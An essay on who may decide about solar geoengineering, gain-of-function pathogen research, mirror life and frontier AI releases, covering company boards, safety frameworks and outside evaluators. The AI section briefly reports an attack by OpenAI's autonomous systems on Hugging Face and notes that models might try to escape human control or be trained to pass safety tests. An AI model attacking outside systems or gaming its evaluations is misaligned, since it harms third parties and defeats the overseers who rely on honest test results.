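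Stardust addressed part of this in May 2026, when it released several papers and disclosed that its particles are made of amorphous silica and calcium carbonate. Keith, of SCoPEx, liked some of the chemistry but saw no reason to think the particles would be safer than sulphates, and feared that a well-funded company would oversell them. Daniele Visioni, a climate scientist at Cornell, complained that Stardust was writing the rules of a contest it stood to profit from winning. But two researchers at the University of Lisbon found the company unusually open about the details and thought patents mattered less to it than people assume.

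The complaint about secrecy is therefore weaker than it was. Thompson's deeper complaint is that "legitimacy is not something one can author for oneself". On this view, Stardust could meet every standard it has written and still lack the right to decide, because that right has to come from other people. Thompson is particularly uneasy that the papers propose a technical system for states to coordinate a cooling programme, and that this system is built around particles Stardust could supply and a tagging technique it is patenting.

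Stardust's side has a reasonable answer: *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (Kushnir et al., 2026) argues that engineered particles can help build the measurement tools any decision would need. States could hardly police an agreement without knowing who had put what into the stratosphere. But if the monitoring works only with one company's particles, a government that adopts it has already moved towards choosing that company as its supplier.

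Thompson's principle applies more widely than Thompson applies it. DSG is helping to build a platform for governing geoengineering research, and a group of concerned institutions cannot confer legitimacy on itself either. A broad coalition that includes the people affected would be better placed than a single firm with investors to repay, but for its decisions to be legitimate, somebody outside it would still have to accept them.

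Stardust's most advanced tests seem not to have happened. The company planned to begin them in April 2026, using a modified plane flying at about 18 kilometres. The plane would draw in stratospheric air and expose it to particles on board, releasing essentially none outside. SRM360's *Stardust*, an entry in a tracker of outdoor experiments, cites later reporting that the company has no current plans for outdoor tests.

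Stardust may have done some earlier experiments. Politico reported in 2025 that a 2023 pitch to investors had mentioned outdoor experiments the public had not heard about, using "test particles" at low altitude. Stardust replied that these were equipment checks with materials such as the white smoke used in air shows, and did not count as geoengineering experiments, but SRM360 counts them as such. The smoke was presumably harmless, but a company that can define "experiment" for itself can also choose when it has to tell anyone.

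### Public money and invited guests

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is the public alternative. It is spending £56.8 million on a programme called Exploring Climate Cooling, and its published conditions for outdoor tests include an environmental assessment and consultation with people nearby. ARIA answers to a government that voters can remove, and it has no particle to sell. Public funding and local consultation may give enough authority for a small experiment whose effects stay close to the site.

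Deployment is different, because British voters are less than 1% of humanity. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) acknowledges that there is no agreement on who would decide whether to use the technology or who would control it. The agency also funds research on governance, including crisis simulations in which the participants failed to agree on any framework. Trish Lavery, who led a related study, points out that a country that never wants to use geoengineering may still want to know what it would mean if someone else did. That is a good argument for public research, provided the results reach those countries in a form they can check.

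The field's organisers have also tried to include more people by inviting them. Heatmap's *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a closed-door meeting of more than 250 people from six continents in Reykjavik in October 2026. Advanced Research for Climate Emergencies (ARC), an initiative of the non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy, hosted the meeting and offered to pay the travel costs of Indigenous, youth and Global South leaders. ARC's web page, *The Global Risk and Stabilization Summit*, listed such groups among those "whose engagement is critical for legitimacy".

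But the organisers had already decided the meeting's purpose. SRM360's *The Global Risk and Stabilization Summit 2026* quotes their announcement, which spoke of building networks to grow the field "by orders of magnitude" in money and people by 2035. Guests at such a meeting can argue about how the field should grow, and their presence may make the field seem more legitimate, but they are poorly placed to say that it should not grow at all.

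Two people from DSG who took part in the ARC summit reported in *Big ambitions, bigger questions* that only a small share of participants came from the Global South and climate-vulnerable communities. They also reported that the consent of Arctic peoples got less attention than it had at a larger Arctic conference in the same city a few days earlier. The summit did not, however, claim to decide anything for the world.

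### The campaign for non-use and the talks in Nairobi

Hundreds of researchers have signed a call for governments to adopt a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, which would rule out using the technology and end public funding for research on it. On its site, the campaign rejects "planetary techno-fixes as a climate policy option". *Precaution means non-use* (University of Amsterdam, 2026) reports a similar view from some legal researchers, who found that international law weighs against solar geoengineering.

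The signatories are as self-selected as the guests in Reykjavik, but they are asking governments to decide, and some governments agree with them. Unlike academics, ministers can speak for their countries, and the conference of African environment ministers has made its opposition clear, according to Geoengineering Monitor's *geoengineering the stratosphere*, an overview by opponents of the technology.

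The campaign's weak point is its stance on research. Thompson warns that bans drive research towards less accountable people, and Scott says the American government left the field to private companies by failing to invest. Neither can show that more public money would have kept Stardust away. Still, ending public funding would stop ARIA and leave Stardust's investors free to carry on, even though the campaigners worry about private control. The Council of the European Union called in 2026 for a narrower moratorium that covers deployment but not research, as *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (April'2026)* noted.

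Governments have tried and failed to agree on geoengineering at the UN Environment Assembly, which is open to every UN member. In 2019 Switzerland and several other countries proposed that the UN's environment programme assess geoengineering technologies. They withdrew the draft after the United States and Saudi Arabia opposed it. In 2024 Switzerland proposed a group of experts on solar geoengineering. African countries wanted the text to support non-use, but other countries would not accept that, and Switzerland withdrew the proposal.

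Neither draft would have authorised or banned anything. The delegates could not agree on how to collect information, partly because they suspected that an official study would make the technology look respectable or would be the first step towards restricting it. Their failure to agree does not imply permission, but it does mean that a researcher who wanted the world's approval for a test would not know where to apply.

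### Who could afford to go ahead

Because there are no agreed rules, it matters a lot who is able to act. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026), published at Harvard in November, reports a researcher's finding that rogue billionaires are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature. The popular fear is of a "Greenfinger", a billionaire who decides to save the world alone.

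*The cost of stratospheric aerosol injection through 2100* (2020) supports this conclusion. It put the price at about $18 billion a year for each degree Celsius of warming avoided, which is beyond individuals and small states. All the money Stardust has raised would cover about a day and a half of that spending. The spending would also have to continue for decades, because stopping could cause termination shock. If costs scaled down evenly, which they probably wouldn't, a billionaire could pay for a hundredth of a degree of cooling at roughly $180 million a year, but the effect would be too small to detect.

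There are obstacles besides money. Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) concluded in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* that cooling the planet by 1°C by the middle of the century would require a fleet of a hundred or more specialised aircraft, and that only the United States and China could do it at scale over the objections of other countries.

This is reassuring about billionaires but less so about great powers. The United States and China have no more authority over the rest of the world's weather than Stardust does. If either decided to go ahead, the countries that objected would have far less chance of stopping it than Mexico had of stopping a startup from launching balloons.

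## Who decided whether pathogens may be made more dangerous?

The United States has been making decisions about pathogen research for everyone since at least 2011, mainly through its research budget. Within the country, the power to decide has moved several times, from scientists and their funder to advisers, then to government departments and finally to the White House.

### Two papers on bird flu

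By late 2011 two teams had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. The natural virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not pass from person to person. Ron Fouchier led one team, in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other, at the universities of Wisconsin-Madison and Tokyo. The teams hoped to learn which changes would make bird flu a pandemic threat, so that health authorities could watch for them.

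Both teams worked under a single award from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) notes that the United States then had no general policy on creating viruses that could cause a pandemic. The scientists proposed the work, the NIH paid for it, and the public argument started only when the papers were ready to publish.

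American officials then asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review the papers. The viruses already existed, so the board could only advise on who should read about them, and it had no legal power to block or change the papers. It first recommended that the journals leave out details that could help somebody misuse the work. In March 2012, after seeing revised versions, it supported full publication, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other.

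In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in experiments to make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals, and they kept it up for a year. They deserve some credit for delaying their own research. But the pause bound only the people who signed it, and they decided when to end it.

### The funder writes the rules

In 2013 the NIH's parent department, Health and Human Services, set seven criteria for funding such work on H5N1. A proposal that met them also had to pass a review at the department, above the funding agency, and a refusal there was final. Epstein considers the first criterion, that the virus could arise naturally, the most important. If a virus could not arise naturally, the laboratory would be the only likely source of the disease it was studying.

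Accidents in 2014 weakened trust in even the best laboratories. Government scientists shipped live anthrax by mistake, contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1 and found forgotten vials of smallpox virus. One group of scientists called for a halt to creating potential pandemic pathogens until the risks had been measured objectively. Another group, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that the research was safe and essential.

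In October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The head of an agency could still exempt a project if it was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. After two international symposia, a commissioned risk assessment and a new report from the advisory board, the health department adopted a permanent review framework in December 2017 and lifted its pause. The framework covered any experiment likely to produce a highly transmissible and highly virulent human pathogen, whatever organism the scientists started with.

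The department reviewed only four projects under this framework in seven years. It approved two with changes, funded the less risky parts of a third and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey that Epstein cites, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Some may have misunderstood the definition or worked at the same institution, but if not, the department was not reviewing most of this research.

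One likely weakness was that the funder could decide whether the rules applied to its own grants. The NIH twice concluded that they did not cover coronavirus research it was funding at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. But it required the institute to stop and report back if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. The NIH says the viruses in that project were too different from SARS-CoV-2 to have produced it, and nobody has established how the pandemic began. Epstein thinks the NIH was within its rights. Even so, one American agency decided, by interpreting a definition, whether anyone else would review an experiment in China whose risks extended to every country.

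In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy, though it was narrower than the one it had proposed the year before (University of Nebraska Medical Center, *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, 2024). Epstein criticises the policy for dropping the requirement that a new pathogen be a credible source of a future pandemic. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that told officials to revise or replace it within 120 days and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, 2025).

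The replacement US rules on high-risk pathogen research are dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. Forty projects had been on hold since 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网.

### Once in a thousand years, or once in 33 billion

Officials had to make these decisions without an agreed estimate of the danger. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on research intended to create novel potential pandemic pathogens*, called for a halt until there was a rigorous and credible way to assess the risk, and made a rough estimate themselves. American laboratories working with dangerous agents had reported four infections in high-containment facilities over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% a year for each laboratory. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance that an infected worker would start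 an uncontrolled outbreak at between 5% and 60%, which implies a pandemic risk of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year. Ten laboratories working for ten years would then have roughly a 1% to 10% chance of starting a pandemic.

Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, replied in 2015 with a far lower estimate for the Rotterdam laboratory:

| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
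|---|---|---|
| Chance of a laboratory infection, per laboratory-year | 1 in 500 | Under 1 in a million |
| Chance that the infection spreads | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% |
| Chance of both, per laboratory-year | About 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Under 1 in 33 billion |

The two estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million. Fouchier first lowered the starting infection rate to less than one per 70,000 person-years because none of the reported infections involved a virus. He then divided that rate by ten for sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs, cut the result by 65% because the staff were vaccinated, and cut it by another 80% because they would take antiviral drugs after an exposure. He divided the chance of spread by 100 because vaccinated and treated people should shed less virus, by another 100 because exposed workers would go into quarantine, and by two because the virus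 was adapted to ferrets.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, objected to nearly every step. Zero viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is consistent with a true rate as high as about 0.15% a year, close to their own figure. The NIH's infectious disease laboratories had recorded three infections in 634,500 hours of high-containment work, or about 1% per full-time worker per year. Lipsitch and Inglesby considered the factors of ten for better equipment and 100 for quarantine arbitrary. Drugs and vaccines together would probably make an infected person five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times.

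A more basic problem is that the safeguards can fail together. Quarantine and prompt drug treatment both depend on somebody noticing the exposure, and in most laboratory infections nobody finds the cause. In three recent accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), staff had taken dangerous material out of high containment because they thought it was harmless. Good cabinets in the original laboratory give little protection once the material has left. Multiplying the safeguards' failure probabilities as if they were independent therefore makes the risk look much too small.

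Fouchier's point about ferrets also weakens the case for the research. If a virus that spreads among ferrets probably would not spread well among people, health authorities learn less from knowing which mutations help it spread among ferrets.

Fouchier is right that the other side's numbers come from laboratories of very different kinds, and Lipsitch and Inglesby accept that the extra precautions in Rotterdam should lower the estimated risk. A decade of transmission studies on other flu viruses had also passed without a recorded laboratory infection. The true risk for a very careful laboratory is probably below Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, but there is little reason to believe it is anywhere near one in 33 billion.

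Fouchier knew the laboratory best, but he also had a patent in the field and funding from the NIH and the European Union for this kind of work. Lipsitch and Inglesby were campaigning for a moratorium. They sensibly proposed having impartial assessors judge the disputed safeguards, but an assessor could not have removed all the doubt, because nobody had good data on how well the safeguards worked.

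Suppose an official is 99% sure that Fouchier is right. The 1% chance that he is wrong leaves a pandemic risk of at least one in a million per laboratory-year, more than 30,000 times Fouchier's upper figure. On the assumptions Fouchier was criticising, a pandemic would kill between about 17 million and 1.6 billion people, so this doubt amounts to at least 17 expected deaths a year for each laboratory. The decision depends mostly on how much doubt people should have to live with, and virologists have no special standing to decide that for them.

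### How the 2026 policy reaches a decision

The Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research (United States Government, 2026) covers work that could have serious consequences for society by making a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat, giving it new hosts, or bringing back an extinct one. Federal agencies may not fund a project that aims at such a result or has a substantial risk of producing it. If a project only might produce such a result, they may fund it after an independent review.

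The lead scientist must first attest in writing whether the project falls into either group. If it might, a committee at the scientist's own institution helps weigh the risks and benefits. That committee needs at least five members with expertise in the life sciences, and the policy encourages institutions to add people from the local community. An official at the institution certifies the application. The funding agency checks the attestations, can flag projects that the scientists missed, and sends any potentially dangerous project it wants to fund to a single review body for the whole government.

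The review body should give its recommendation within 90 days, "to the extent practicable". Its members are officials and experts in fields from microbiology to ethics and law enforcement. They must have no conflicts of interest, and the body must disclose their names. It is independent of the scientists, but the funding agencies and other departments set it up, and the funding agency makes the final decision on the money. Brenna Doran, a consultant quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), asked "who chooses who sits at the table". The policy reserves no seat for anyone from another country.

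Most projects will never reach the review body, because the scientist will attest that they are not dangerous. The body may audit up to 25% of these attestations each year but does not have to audit any. A false attestation that the agency misses therefore has at least a three-in-four chance of escaping that year's audit.

The penalties are meant to make up for this. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose their current federal funding and any new federal life-science funding for up to five years. If an experiment unexpectedly turns dangerous, the scientist must stop and report it within 24 hours, and failing to recognise the problem can bring the same penalties.

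Delarosa, Sharkey and Hollo (2025), in *Ethical criteria for self-identifying societal risk associated with dangerous gain-of-function research*, noted that the executive order already made institutions' own committees central to identifying dangerous work. The earlier federal board, on which they had experience, included a bioethicist. The new review body also has ethicists, but a local committee doesn't have to include any, and it may be the first to judge how an experiment could affect society.

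The head of an agency can ask for a faster review, within 30 days, if the project's likely benefits exceed its risks and it either responds directly to a declared health or agricultural emergency or is critical to national security. Unlike the 2014 pause, the policy has no waiver, so even in a pandemic an agency could not fund work that meets the definition of dangerous research.

Under a footnote to the definition, however, reviewers should weigh a project's possible contribution to medicines and vaccines against its possible harm. Sufficiently useful experiments might therefore fall outside the ban, and scientists will find it hard to predict which ones.

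Agencies had 120 days to explain how they would apply these rules. In mid-November 2026, *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's running list of rule changes, still showed the NIH's guidance as pending and the flagged research as paused.

### What federal money cannot reach

According to the policy's first footnote, stopping all such work by "all U.S. entities" would take a new statute. The Congressional Research Service reports that the United States has no general law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties. A federal programme controls who may possess and use listed pathogens and toxins, but private research is otherwise mostly free of federal oversight.

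An institution that takes federal life-science money must check all its research, including projects that others pay for, and report any dangerous ones to its main federal funder. The government "strongly" encourages it to stop them. A laboratory with no federal money gets only encouragement and a warning that ignoring it may count against a later application. A private donor could therefore pay for an experiment that the NIH is not allowed to fund, much as Stardust's investors can pay for work on cooling particles that a public agency might refuse. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that cryptocurrency fortunes have gone into pandemic prevention research.

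### Lost preparedness or too narrow a ban

Many infectious disease experts think the policy already goes too far. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2026) says that the policy's definitions are broad, its penalties are high, and its line between dangerous and potentially dangerous work is ambiguous. The complaint about ambiguity seems right, because the policy allows potentially dangerous research after review but also says that the required safety plan "is not a plan" for carrying out such research.

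The experts also fear that scientists will avoid any research close to the limit of what the rules allow. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) reports that Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, thinks this is the intention. In *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, ASM's Allen Segal told CIDRAP that the country should pay for safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

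The paused tuberculosis projects support this view, since tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. The argument is weaker for experiments that create new pandemic viruses. The CDC did send teams to Cambodia after finding mutations there that the ferret studies had identified. But Lipsitch and Inglesby point out that the 2009 pandemic flu virus lacked one of the main warning mutations, so watching for it could have directed attention elsewhere. The existing framework examined four projects in seven years, which makes it hard to believe some experts' claim that existing safeguards were good enough.

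Others think the policy should go further. An article in Scientific American argued that society can accept an accident that kills a few people during necessary research, but that these experiments "place the world's population at risk". *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) drew on the Nuremberg Code to argue that researchers should use safer methods where these bring the same benefits. Members of Congress have introduced bills to restrict the research, including the Risky Research Review Act, which would create a board to review federal funding for it.

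The government's reasoning supports the wider ban. Its policy is that the most dangerous research should not happen "domestically or abroad in any circumstance", and a virus that escapes from a private laboratory is as harmful as one from a university. But a wider ban would first need clearer definitions, because breaking a vague law could make a scientist a criminal, not just cost them grant money. Lipsitch, who has wanted stricter controls for years, told Reardon that officials could apply the present wording in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive".

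### Why American officials?

American officials have influence over research abroad because scientists in other countries want American funding and have to accept its conditions. The CDC inspects the Rotterdam laboratory every three years, as does the Dutch government. Dutch voters can vote out their own government but not the American one, and people in Nigeria or Indonesia can vote out neither, though a flu pandemic would reach them too.

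The 2026 policy applies American standards to foreign laboratories that take federal money and cuts off research in "countries of concern". It may well make those laboratories safer. But its stated reason for banning dangerous research is the danger to "Americans", and people elsewhere benefit only because the same virus would threaten them too.

A government may refuse to fund an experiment for almost any reason, because it does not owe anyone the research. Refusing could still lead to deaths abroad if the research would have produced a vaccine, but foreign governments remain free to fund it themselves. Approving an experiment puts people at risk who had no part in the decision and cannot opt out, so it needs much more justification than the consent of American taxpayers. The United States is therefore more justified in its bans than it was in its earlier decisions to fund the H5N1 experiments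 and the two projects it approved under the 2017 framework.

Researchers have suggested sharing the decision more widely. In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) called for published reviews and a serious effort to agree on an international approach. *What next for gain-of-function research in Europe?* also called for regulators and funders in different countries to work together. But it described public engagement largely as explaining the research, convincing taxpayers and reassuring the neighbours, none of which gives the public a way to refuse.

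*Beyond Fauci* (Patnaik, 2026) describes oversight as still "overwhelmingly national and fragmented". In November 2026, governments at the World Health Organization were negotiating a system for sharing pathogens and the benefits of studying them, but had not yet worked out specific language on biosecurity. The Biological Weapons Convention permits work that makes pathogens more dangerous if its purpose is peaceful.

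### Mirror life

Scientists handled mirror life differently from H5N1. Many molecules in living things, such as proteins and DNA, come in only one of two mirror-image forms. A mirror organism would be a microbe built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but in theory it could threaten all life on Earth, partly because immune systems might fail to recognise it.

In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had been working towards mirror cells, warned in *Science* that nobody should create such organisms without compelling evidence that they would be safe, and asked funders not to support attempts to make them. The flu researchers had paused only after they had made their viruses and were waiting to publish their papers. The mirror-life scientists spoke up before anyone had a finished result to defend, which must have made it easier, although some of them were giving up a line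 of work.

Scientists who give up their own project need no mandate to do so, and they have more credibility than outsiders who want to stop somebody else's. But they cannot bind anyone who disagrees, and neither could the SETI researchers who agreed not to answer a signal before consultations. Researchers are still divided over whether a ban makes sense at this stage.

The 2026 policy went further and, in two footnotes, barred federal agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms. A private laboratory or a foreign government could still pay for it. According to 虎嗅网, no government has yet passed a law against creating them.

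## Who decides whether a frontier AI model is built and released?

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would soon release its Astra model broadly, even though its hacking abilities had reached a level the company calls "critical". According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI planned to limit the most powerful of those abilities to trusted testers at first. OpenAI had set the threshold itself and also decided how to respond when the model crossed it, though its compromise may have been sensible.

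### Executives, boards and shareholders

At the leading companies, executives usually decide whether to build and release a model, but a board of directors can overrule or replace them, so it matters who controls the board. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes. At Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold roughly half.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. It also set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the company went public in November 2026. Outside investors can now buy its shares, but people who own none are just as exposed to the company's mistakes.

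A non-profit foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's business. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that the foundation's safety committee could halt a release, even one that the company's own thresholds would allow. This veto does not depend on the chief executive, but the committee's members are directors of the same organisation, and the public does not choose them.

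A formal power to decide can also be weak in practice. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within a week after almost all the staff threatened to leave.

Each company also has a safety framework, a document that lists the dangerous abilities it will test for and the safeguards it will add if a model has them. The researcher Ajeya Cotra noted in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. But a company can rewrite its own framework. In its first version, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models, but it weakened that promise in a new version in February 2026. OpenAI's 2025 version allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

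### What governments can require

Neither the European Union nor the United States makes companies get approval before they train or release a general-purpose model. China comes closer, because a public chatbot there has to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, but much of that assessment concerns political content.

Under the EU's AI Act, companies must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most capable models. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce this with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more, and it can tell a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. No other Western authority has as strong a power over frontier models, but the Commission can use it only for the European market, and in practice mostly after a release. If the company had already published the model's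 weights, a recall could not remove the copies people had downloaded.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. Each company decides what its framework commits it to, and the state can enforce those commitments. Violations of the law carry penalties of up to $1 million each, which is very little for companies of this size.

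New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor and the legislature later agreed to drop that clause. The clause would have let a court rule that a release was wrong even if the company had followed its own framework.

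The federal government has mostly relied on voluntary promises. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with his policy. In September 2026 Trump and six companies signed a White House accord on what they called "Super Intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

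Voluntary arrangements depend on the company agreeing to take part each time. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). Anthropic may have had good reasons, but no British law required it to explain its decision.

### The grounds the companies offer

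Companies offer reasons why people should accept their decisions, though they rarely say outright that they have a right to decide for everyone. One reason is the good that AI will do. Anthropic (2026) describes its mission as developing advanced AI for "the long-term benefit of humanity", and OpenAI's 2018 charter says that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity".

The benefits could be enormous, and if a delayed model would have helped to cure a disease, people die because of the delay. But these benefits are a justification, like the rot in Tom's oak, and do not give the companies authority. OpenAI calls its duty to humanity "fiduciary". A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, manages somebody else's affairs and is normally appointed, and can be removed, by a client, by a court or under a statute. Humanity did not appoint OpenAI and has no way to remove it.

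A company that pays to build a model owns it, and may make most business decisions about it within the law. But ownership does not entitle anyone to endanger other people. For example, the owner of a dam may decide how much electricity to sell, but the people downstream have a fair claim to a say in whether the dam is safe.

Anthropic also argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier. This assumes both that someone worse would otherwise build it and that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals. Every company can claim to be the most careful, but only one can be right, and even that company should need permission from someone else to build and release a frontier model.

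Some companies have consulted the public. In 2023 Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the results. OpenAI ran a similar exercise in 2025 with about 1,000 people from several countries. Participants could say how a model should behave, but the companies didn't ask them whether to build it. Bebo's less serious vote on what to tell the planet Gliese 581c similarly didn't ask whether to send a message at all.

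### What outside evaluators may do

The companies' most promising answer is to let outsiders check their work. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so that they could report incidents and check that the company was keeping its safety commitments. Altman made a similar promise that month, after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

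The companies and the evaluators then had to agree on who would control what the evaluators published. Amodei had said the evaluators should publish "without editorial control". But *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets. The fear is reasonable, since an evaluator who works inside one company could later join another. Yet the facts a company most wants to protect, such as how it trains a model, can also show how dangerous the model is.

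Two days after that report, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had started work inside the company. The team has six members. Its terms are better than those METR had for an earlier review of Anthropic's risk report, and in some ways better than those OpenAI gave Apollo Research, another evaluator, in November:

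| Arrangement | Can the evaluator publish? | What can the company hold back? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment risks, on the earlier terms | Only if Anthropic does not veto it | Any part of the review |
| METR inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Yes, with no veto | Some sensitive information |
| Apollo Research inside OpenAI, from November 2026 | Yes, in two reports | Confidential information, and what staff say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

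Anthropic did not use the earlier terms to hide anything in that review, though the terms look bad as written. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company redacted nothing and that they changed none of their own conclusions.

A second METR review shows that an evaluator without a veto can still give the public valuable information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the risk that AI would dangerously speed up AI research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done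 so. Readers therefore learned that a well-informed outsider doubted the company's account, though METR could not make the company act on those doubts.

OpenAI's programme, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, has four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their assignments are narrow. Transluce has six weeks to study how well OpenAI's tests catch problems such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo has a team of six for four months, and *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

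*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI will not confirm something its staff have said, Apollo may report the refusal. These are decent protections because readers will at least know that something is missing.

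Many safety researchers were still disappointed. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that this kind of work had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

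Neither company has given its evaluators the power to stop a release. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility". This weakens Amodei's comparison with the supervisors who work inside banks, because bank supervisors act under legislation and report to authorities that can order a bank to change its behaviour. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also thinks METR and Anthropic are too close, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

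The companies also choose their evaluators and sometimes pay them. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and has said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic deserves some credit for saying so, but it is still awkward to call an evaluator independent when the company it evaluates is paying it.

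Even a fully independent evaluator would have a harder job than an accountant auditing a company's books. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that a company may simply have trained its models to do well on the tests. Until there is a standard to audit against, evaluators can report evidence and their own judgement, but they cannot certify that a model is safe, much less that the company had the right to take the risk.

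### Two companies and the internet's encryption

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps messages and payments secret and proves who sent them, so the weaknesses could affect almost everyone who goes online.

In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI say they promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They do not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They urge everyone to move to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer standards that use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses.

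The case for withholding the methods is strong. Nobody could have taken them back after publication, and attackers might have used them at once, but replacing the cryptography in banks, phones and power stations takes years. The companies can still publish later. The weaknesses had always existed, and finding them early gives defenders more time. People can also follow the advice without knowing the details, because the remedy is the same whichever algorithm is weak.

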